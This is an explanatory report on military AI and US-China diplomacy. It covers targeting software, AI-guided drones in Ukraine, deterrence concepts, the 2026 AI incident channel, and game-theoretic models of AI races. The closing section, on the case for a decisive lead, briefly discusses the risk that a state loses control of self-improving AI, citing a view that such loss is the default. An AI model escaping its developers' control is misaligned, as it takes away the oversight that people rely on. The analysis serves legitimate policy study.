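# AI and international security, and the US-China talks on military and strategic AI

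## The basic ideas: AI, deterrence and rivalry between states

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human skill or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, translating an intercepted message or writing a computer program. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and both governments see their position in the field as part of their national strength. Since 2023 they have also tried to discuss the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

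The agreement is puzzling because neither government has become less eager to win. In January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a strategy in which the secretary described military AI as a race where "speed wins". Commanders were to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In April 2025 Xi Jinping likewise told the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top decision-making bodies, that China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also called AI a "strategic technology"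 at that session, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025).

Both governments have confirmed the September agreement, in nearly the same words. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes a White House fact sheet that announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's state news agency reported the same two steps in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The difference is in the name. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which since September 2026 has been the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House says that the two sides agreed to use it, while Xinhua's dispatch has only "AI". (Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a system that would outdo the best humans at nearly everything, so American official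 texts can easily mislead a newcomer.)

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and a central figure in the talks, sees no contradiction between racing China on AI and warning about the risks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a November speech he presented the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Whether it makes sense to do both depends on how AI affects the military relationship between nuclear-armed rivals. Most of the terms used to discuss that question come from nuclear strategy and predate AI.

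### What AI does for a defence ministry

Much of AI's military value comes from analyzing data. Satellites, radars, drones and listening posts collect far more data than human analysts can review. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs a platform called Maven Smart System, which combines data from different sensors and detects objects in real time. Other software also recommends targets to officers, for instance by ranking what the sensors have found and matching it with the weapons in range.

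AI can also steer drones, which is especially useful when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. According to Lonergan, AI's possible military advantages include autonomous movement, target-finding, better intelligence analysis and faster office work. Lonergan cites the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as recent demonstrations.

Models that write code well can also find flaws in it. A defender can repair a flaw, but an attacker can use it to break into a network, such as that of a power company or an air-defence unit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's allegation that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks. He called the American lead the best defence against them. His allegation shows why finance ministers and generals now worry about the same software.

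The newest addition is the AI agent, a program that uses tools such as databases or other programs to pursue a goal through many steps, without a person directing each one. The Pentagon's January strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

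In public debate, people often use the term "military AI" for systems that raise quite different problems, and so confuse them. A *decision-support system* analyses information or recommends actions to a human, who makes the decision. For example, it might flag a possible missile launcher for an analyst. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Even a simple munition that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the transmitter meets this definition, and engineers were building such weapons decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is not itself a military system, but an army can build it into one.

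The confusion matters when governments write rules. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a decision-support system whose operators approve each suggested target after a two-second glance, and a duty to test frontier models before release would not cover the radar-hunting munition. Governments also disagree about what *human control* requires, meaning how far a person must be able to understand, decide on and stop a use of force.

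In practice the categories overlap. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service gives staff access to commercial frontier models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the January strategy calls for the newest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release. A model that a company sells to accountants may therefore be used to help plan military operations a month later. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spread even further, because a state or an armed group can use them without having its own AI industry.

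### Deterrence and the terms around it

*Deterrence* means persuading an adversary not to attack by making the likely losses greater than the likely gains. For example, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe so that anyone planning to attack a NATO ally must consider the risk of nuclear retaliation. A defender can also deter by making an attack likely to fail, which is one argument for missile defence. Either way, the adversary must believe that the defender can carry out the threat and would do so. Anything that changes those beliefs changes deterrence, including a new technology that nobody has yet tried in war.

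Between nuclear powers, the belief depends mainly on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden in the ocean provides this capability, because an attacker who destroyed every base on land would still face the submarine's missiles. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may feel in a crisis that it has to use them early or lose them.

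*Strategic stability* exists when nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons out of fear. In the later Cold War, neither the American nor the Soviet government could expect to escape retaliation by firing first, because both had missile submarines at sea. One of these conditions can hold without the other, as when two states each feel secure against a surprise attack but still keep adding warheads.

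Diplomats have lately used "strategic stability" in a broader sense that does not necessarily concern missiles. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed what Fudan University (2026) describes as "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", meaning the relationship as a whole, including trade. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine.

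*Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state monitors, orders and releases its nuclear weapons. When a satellite detects the heat of a rocket launch, radar crews check the warning, a president decides what to do, and missile crews verify that any order they receive is genuine. Every nuclear-armed state is secretive about these systems. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report a working assumption that AI has so far been used in them mainly for support tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, but they describe the extent of its use as an area of growing uncertainty.

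*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can be deliberate, accidental or the result of one side misreading the other. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both sides took steps to avoid escalation and the fighting was brief. Still, a Pakistani commander could have interpreted a strike on such a base as the start of an attack on the country's nuclear forces, whatever India intended.

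A *security dilemma* arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that it responds in kind. China's nuclear build-up and the American reaction to it are close to a textbook case. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have begun to keep a few warheads with its operational forces, apparently to make its second strike more secure. SIPRI finds that American advocates of nuclear weapons cite China's new deployments as a reason for the United States to deploy more warheads. This cycle can continue even if neither side is planning an attack. Reassuring words alone seldom end it, because a state that was planning an attack would buy much the same equipment, and its rival cannot see its intentions.

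China used much of this vocabulary in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes. It listed risks including strategic miscalculation, the escalation of conflicts and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". In writing, at least, the American and Chinese governments name some of the same dangers.

### The three largest arsenals

The United States and Russia have far more nuclear warheads than China. SIPRI estimates that China had about 620 in January 2026, up from around 600 a year before. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's military stockpile, the warheads available for use, at perhaps 4,400. The commander of US Strategic Command gave a somewhat higher figure in March, about 4,600. The American stockpile is estimated at about 3,700, the lower end of the range that The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, citing SIPRI, gives for the United States and Russia.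 Larger numbers in the press usually include retired warheads awaiting dismantling. TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise* uses this broader count, which gives the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each.

Nuclear arsenals differ as much in readiness as in size. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is thought to store the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that at most 34 are with operational forces. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 it would have only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, however, than either the United States or Russia.

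These are all outside estimates. Kristensen and Korda work from what is known of each country's forces and from how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably produced. Until recently they could also use official American and Russian declarations under the New START treaty, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Talks, confidence-building and arms control

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks bring together experts or former officials, who can try out ideas more freely but cannot commit their governments to anything. On AI, Track 2 talks began well before the US and Chinese governments held their own. R. David Edelman drew on seven years in one such dialogue, on AI and national security, in Brookings' *From Geneva*, a July 2026 interview.

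Governments can also reach different kinds of agreement. *Arms control* limits weapons, usually with some way to check compliance. New START capped the number of long-range nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy and required them to exchange data. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The best-known example is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Another is the memorandum on military crisis communications that the United States and China agreed to sign at the September summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

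Lonergan points out that the September arrangements, including the AI incident channel, do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power, or provide for enforcement or verification. The continuing AI race is therefore not evidence that the channel has failed. But the channel gives each side very little to hold the other to, because a government that decides not to answer a call breaks no treaty.

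The main dates in US-China diplomacy on AI are:

- November 2023: Biden–Xi summit, Woodside, California
- May 2024: official talks on AI, Geneva
- November 2024: Biden–Xi meeting, Lima
- May 2026: Trump–Xi summit, Beijing
- September to November 2026: Trump–Xi meetings, Washington and Shenzhen

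## What AI adds to military power

AI gives a country a military advantage when it makes that country better than a particular opponent at finding targets, hitting them, surviving and making decisions. This takes a good enough model, sensors to supply it with data, networks to run it on, people who know when to doubt it, and weapons to act on what it finds. A country can have the world's best model and still get little military use out of it if it lacks the rest.

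Ukraine benefits a lot from modest AI models. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Ukrainian engineers describe training small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips inside a drone. One Ukrainian company sells its simplest guidance module for $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

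The Pentagon relied on one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, for its most sensitive work until the two came into dispute in early 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts how Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, conceded that replacing Claude was slow because of the work needed to fit any model into classified systems, not because of the model's quality.

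### From sensor to strike

Armed forces turn information into a strike through a *targeting cycle*, in which they collect data, detect and identify objects, nominate and approve targets, strike, and assess the result. Maven Smart System, built by Palantir for the Pentagon, covers nearly all of these steps on one screen. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes a fictional strike on a disused community centre, carried out with kinds of software that advanced armies already have. Comparing the two shows which steps take time and where mistakes occur.

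AI greatly reduces the work of collecting data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But a system that combines so many sources also carries over their errors, and an out-of-date entry looks the same on the map as a current one.

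Image-recognition software detects possible targets by scanning the video and drawing a box around each one. There is too much imagery for people to search by hand. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says such software finds about 70 per cent of enemy hardware, in roughly 2.2 seconds. That figure is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because software that flagged every lorry in view would find all the military ones.

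Identification is harder than detection. In Airwars' story, a phone near a community centre sends a text message, which a program translates as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and no translator is on duty. Other software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based partly on his calls and online contacts. The army treats anyone who scores seven or more as an enemy fighter.

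Software that scores people in this way can flag far more civilians than fighters even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 200 of a town's 10,000 people are fighters, and that the software correctly classifies nine in ten fighters and nine in ten civilians. It will flag 180 of the fighters, but also 980 of the 9,800 civilians. More than five in six of the people on its list will be civilians, and that share would be even higher if fighters were rarer.

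A 2019 case shows the difference between detecting a vehicle and identifying who is in it. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, retells the account of the survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it.

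Nominating a target means proposing it for attack, usually along with a weapon to use. Maven ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to another by hand. Humans still decide whether to approve a target, and AI mainly changes how many of these decisions an officer faces in an hour. The analyst in Airwars' story has three minutes and skips some of the evidence.

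During the strike, AI can steer the weapon over the last stretch to its target. Assessment, the final step, is the easiest for armies to neglect. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Without that check, an army cannot tell whether its software is making targeting better or worse. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

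### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The first reason to use AI in Ukraine is that it helps small attack drones cope with jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and AI guidance flies the drone the rest of the way even if radio noise cuts the link.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation of this kind raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These claims are consistent, since an army needs about eight drones for each hit at a 12 per cent hit rate and fewer than two at 75 per cent. However, the figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results. A strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target also counts as a hit. Elsewhere, the same study puts the improvement at three to four times,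 which fits only if the old hit rate was near 20 per cent. A large gain is very likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

At first few units had such drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but it built nearly two million drones of all kinds that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. It has since come much closer. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI guidance spread to short-range drones during 2025 and in 2026 to "middle-strike" drones, which hunt supply lorries far behind the front. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-developed middle-strike drone, in three months, according to *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал.

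The effect on the war is harder to measure. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, counts 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 that analysts could assess. Russia had its first net loss of territory in years that same month. The timing suggests a connection, but Russia's advance had been slowing for months, and 130 is a small number of strikes for a front of about 700 miles.

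Some widely quoted figures have little to do with AI. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, attributes 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones. That figure covers all drones, including the many that a human steers all the way. When CSIS did its interviews, full autonomy was absent from the battlefield and people still made the decision to attack.

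### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Israel has for years used AI systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to combine intelligence and recommend targets in Gaza, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Their use there shows that an army can rely on such software through a long war. Outsiders cannot measure how often the recommendations were right without Israel's own records of whom the software recommended, whom officers approved, and who turned out to be a fighter.

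The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, has produced more figures, nearly all from the American government. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. This averages about 340 a day, in line with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had shortened steps from hours or days to seconds. Michael Conley, an Air Force general, said threat warnings now reached pilots in two or three seconds, down from twenty or thirty minutes.

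It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) summarises an interview in which Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven, called the campaign the first large combat operation "really driven" by technology and AI. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has in range and how many targets its planners prepared before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked how Maven had performed.

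The best measurement of the labour AI saves comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the cell performed as well as the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a tenth of that saving would be large.

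The worst known error of the Iran campaign came on its first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association puts it at over 170. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, and the press has blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to media reports, the building had once been part of a military complex. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software proposed the school as a target or passed along an old database entry that no one checked.

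Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's targeting algorithms reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced them in December 2017. Defenders of targeting software often argue that it will spare civilians by making strikes more accurate, and Somalia is the one place where someone has tried to check this. Recorded civilian harm rose there, but that does not prove that the software caused the rise, because the number of strikes it assisted is still secret and other things about the campaign may have changed.

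### American and Chinese programmes

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy set up seven projects. Besides Agent Network and GenAI.mil, they include Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting, and Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Most of the strategy, though, concerns bureaucracy. Officials who refuse a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any rule that is not set by statute. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. New AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", the wording that Anthropic refused.

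Maven has become a permanent part of the budget, after Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, ordered in March 2026 that it become a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme. The Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles. CSIS infers that Maven has around 80,000 users, based on a count of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

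China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its goal as "intelligentized" warfare. According to recent American research outlined by The Decoder, a technology news site, this is the last of three overlapping phases of modernisation. The PLA first equips itself with modern machines, then links them and their sensors through digital networks, and finally builds AI into how it fights. The current five-year plan, as Lonergan quotes it, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", but this is a national ambition for science and industry and gives little idea of what the PLA will field.

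Foreign researchers study what the PLA tries to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 that concern command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. They also report that the PLA is testing AI for uses that would mostly be familiar to American planners: operating crewless combat vehicles, tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and spreading disinformation with deepfakes.

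Their research centre, CSET, also found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned firms or institutes with defence ties. But newer private suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions, though CSET says smaller newcomers still face barriers.

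Procurement requests show what a unit wants, and contracts show what it has paid for, but neither shows that the product works. Secret purchases do not appear in these documents. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, about one in 190. That study used a different set of documents, so the rise from 343 to 2,857 does not measure how fast the PLA's spending has grown.

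### Will AI shift the balance?

Many people in Washington and Beijing expect AI to shift the military balance between the United States and China. For that to happen, the gains from AI would have to be large, one side would have to get them well before the other, and the other would have to be unable to copy or counter them.

AI does save time and labour, but other limits soon constrain what faster targeting can achieve. Axios's sources said that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Cooper, however, says the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than forty days.

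A military can run out of weapons before it runs out of targets. President Zelensky, citing internal Russian documents, says that Moscow plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026). Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). It needs that many because only about a tenth of its attack drones get through Russian air defences, according to an estimate by the British institute RUSI (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*).

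Greater accuracy means fewer weapons are needed for each hit. If AI guidance raises a drone's chance of a hit from 15 to 75 per cent, one drone can replace five. China also has far more targets than Iran, so fast targeting would stay useful for longer in a war with China, but it would also use up American missile stocks faster. The size of the gain from AI therefore depends heavily on how many weapons each side can build, which a lead in software does not determine.

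Large organisations absorb new tools slowly, which weakens the usual argument that America's lead in frontier models will let it benefit much earlier. Project Maven became a program of record nine years after its founding. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. It also found duplicated work and restrictive data rules. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered the services to hand over, within 30 days, catalogues of their data that a May 2021 memo had already required.

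The PLA may be better than the US military at adopting AI in some respects. In an article summarised by Hvylya, CSET's researchers write that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on many small improvements, while subsidies help Chinese companies adapt civilian products for military use. American defence procurement, they write, has long "moved at a glacial pace". But the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and the Pentagon's strategy lists two decades of combat data among America's main advantages.

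War can also greatly speed up adoption. Ukraine went from a first order of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 to mass use in 2026. American forces have now used Maven in a large air campaign, and the PLA has no similar experience to learn from. This is probably the best argument for an early American lead, but the lead is in experience, gained against an opponent much weaker than China.

The claim that a rival cannot copy or counter the gains is the weakest part of the case. Russia has already copied a good deal, though it has had less success countering them. The Strategist cites the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who says that new variants of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones recognise targets and steer themselves with onboard AI. Russia was also the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming without any AI. As summarised in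 Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar's April 2026 CSIS study of the Russian programme describes a simple method of taking available AI tools, testing them in combat, and producing more of whatever works.

An enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware in weeks, but encryption on the chip makes the software slower to copy. RSIS finds that Russian jamming has not kept pace with AI guidance. Large systems such as Maven are also hard to copy because they need large language models and the computers to run them. For this reason, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses PLA procurement documents to argue for restricting Chinese access to American computing power. Such restrictions would do little to limit $150 guidance modules but would matter more for campaign-planning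 software.

Each side in the Ukraine war has had to keep updating its drones as the other adapts. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that an army's effectiveness now depends largely on how quickly it can design, build, field, adapt and counter such weapons. American software and Chinese manufacturing both help with this. The evidence so far suggests that AI will make both American and Chinese forces considerably more dangerous, but it does not yet support a confident forecast of which will gain more.

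## The AI race and the idea of a decisive lead

If neither Washington nor Beijing can tell which of them will gain more from AI, developing it faster seems the safer course for each. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) how this reasoning can trap states that want only their own safety. He thought the trap was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as with tanks, which can be used for either purpose.

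AI is more like the tank. The same chips can run a chatbot, a program that repairs flaws in a hospital's software, or one that exploits those flaws. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that it does so against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. They concede that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

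### A race between two states

Suppose two equal states are each trying to build a very powerful AI. Each can develop it carefully, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, or fast, with a 25 per cent risk. A fast state beats a careful one, and if both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's choice. Each state values winning at 100, a win by its rival at *r*, and a disaster at 0.

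If both states are careful, they avoid disaster 95 per cent of the time, and each then has an even chance of getting 100 or *r*. Each therefore gets 0.95 × (50 + *r*/2), or 47.5 + 0.475*r*, on average. If only one races, it always wins, but the two avoid disaster only 75 per cent of the time, so the racer averages 75 and its careful rival 0.75*r*. If both race, each averages 0.75 × (50 + *r*/2), or 37.5 + 0.375*r*.

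| What happens | One state's payoff at *r* = 0 | At *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 | 76 |
| It races, the rival is careful | 75 | 75 |
| It is careful, the rival races | 0 | 45 |
| Both race | 37.5 | 60 |

At *r* = 0, a state thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster that ruins both. It does better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 75 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival and 37.5 instead of 0 against one that races. Both therefore race and get 37.5 each, although they would each get 47.5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful is worth little in it because each state gains by breaking the promise.

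At *r* = 60, a state that races against a careful rival gets one point less than if it were careful too, so mutual care is stable if each state trusts the other. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that is careful while its rival races gets 45 instead of 60. Jervis compared such situations to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters will catch the stag if they all stay at their posts, but each will chase a passing hare if he expects the others to leave.

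The threshold between the two situations is *r* ≈ 58, where 47.5 + 0.475*r* equals 75. Just above it, care still requires a great deal of trust. At *r* = 60, a careful state gains 1 point if its trust is justified and loses 15 if it is not, so it needs to be about 94 per cent sure of its rival. At *r* = 80, it needs to be only about 42 per cent sure.

The danger of fast development matters just as much as hostility between the states. If fast development carried a 50 per cent risk instead of 25, the threshold would fall from 58 to about 5. If the risk were above 52.5 per cent, no state would want to race against a careful rival, even at *r* = 0. Two deeply hostile governments could therefore both hold back, provided each believed that rushing was very dangerous and that the other thought so too.

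Real competition is more complicated than the model above. In the United States, private companies largely set the pace, and they race each other as well as China. States can watch one another and change course. Careful work is not always slower, since an accident can delay a laboratory by months. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, points out that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A state could therefore finish first and still gain less than a slower rival.

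### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which any number of teams can choose any level of safety. Their measure of enmity, *e*, equals 1 − *r*/100, so *r* = 60 corresponds to an enmity of 0.4. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

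A high µ means that capability matters more than skipping precautions. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the least to the most capable team possible. At µ = 2, it gains half as much as it would from that increase in capability.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in that case it adds ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Two completely hostile teams with µ = 1 therefore choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the risk is 80 per cent.

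Their formulas also cover teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. For two teams they give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity and a smaller reward for cutting corners both reduce the risk, as one would expect, but knowledge of capabilities surprisingly increases it. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, while one who is far ahead can keep them and still win. When everyone knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

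Spying on a rival's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous. However, the knowledge in this model is only about capability. Inspectors who showed that a rival was taking precautions would instead provide the trust that mutual care requires at *r* = 60.

### The argument for a decisive lead

A *decisive lead* is large enough for its holder to impose its will on its rivals, who could neither resist nor catch up. If such a lead is possible, a rival's win could look nearly as bad as a disaster, and *r* is low. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let it overcome their nuclear forces as well.

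The case for racing to get such a lead needs all of these premises:

1. AI will become able to do AI research by itself, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. The first state to reach that point will pull away before others can catch up or copy it.
3. It will be able to turn better AI into overwhelming military power quickly.
4. It will keep control of the AI.
5. Its rivals will not stop it in time.

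Hendrycks and colleagues imagine making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They do not claim that progress would be a million times faster, but a tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. Even that is far from certain, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and factories cannot produce chips ten times faster just because the researchers think faster.

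A short lead in time could become a large lead in capability when research speeds up, unless the follower can steal or copy the leader's work. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but that gap now equals 30 months of progress at the old pace.

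Turning that capability into military power is harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists possible superweapons, including a missile defence that stops any retaliation and ways of finding an enemy's nuclear submarines, which would threaten the enemy's second-strike capability. A missile shield would need factories, launch sites and years of testing, however capable its designers were. A cyberweapon that disabled a whole country's infrastructure would need much less manufacturing, so it is the most plausible way to turn a brief software lead into dominance. But the country attacked might still have its nuclear weapons.

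The premise about control is the hardest for advocates of racing to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people automated AI research as fast as possible, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". That suggests a risk above the 52.5 per cent at which racing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile. They fear that officials would race anyway, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the two-state model, that preference means *r* is below zero. Arthur Compton, by contrast, set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

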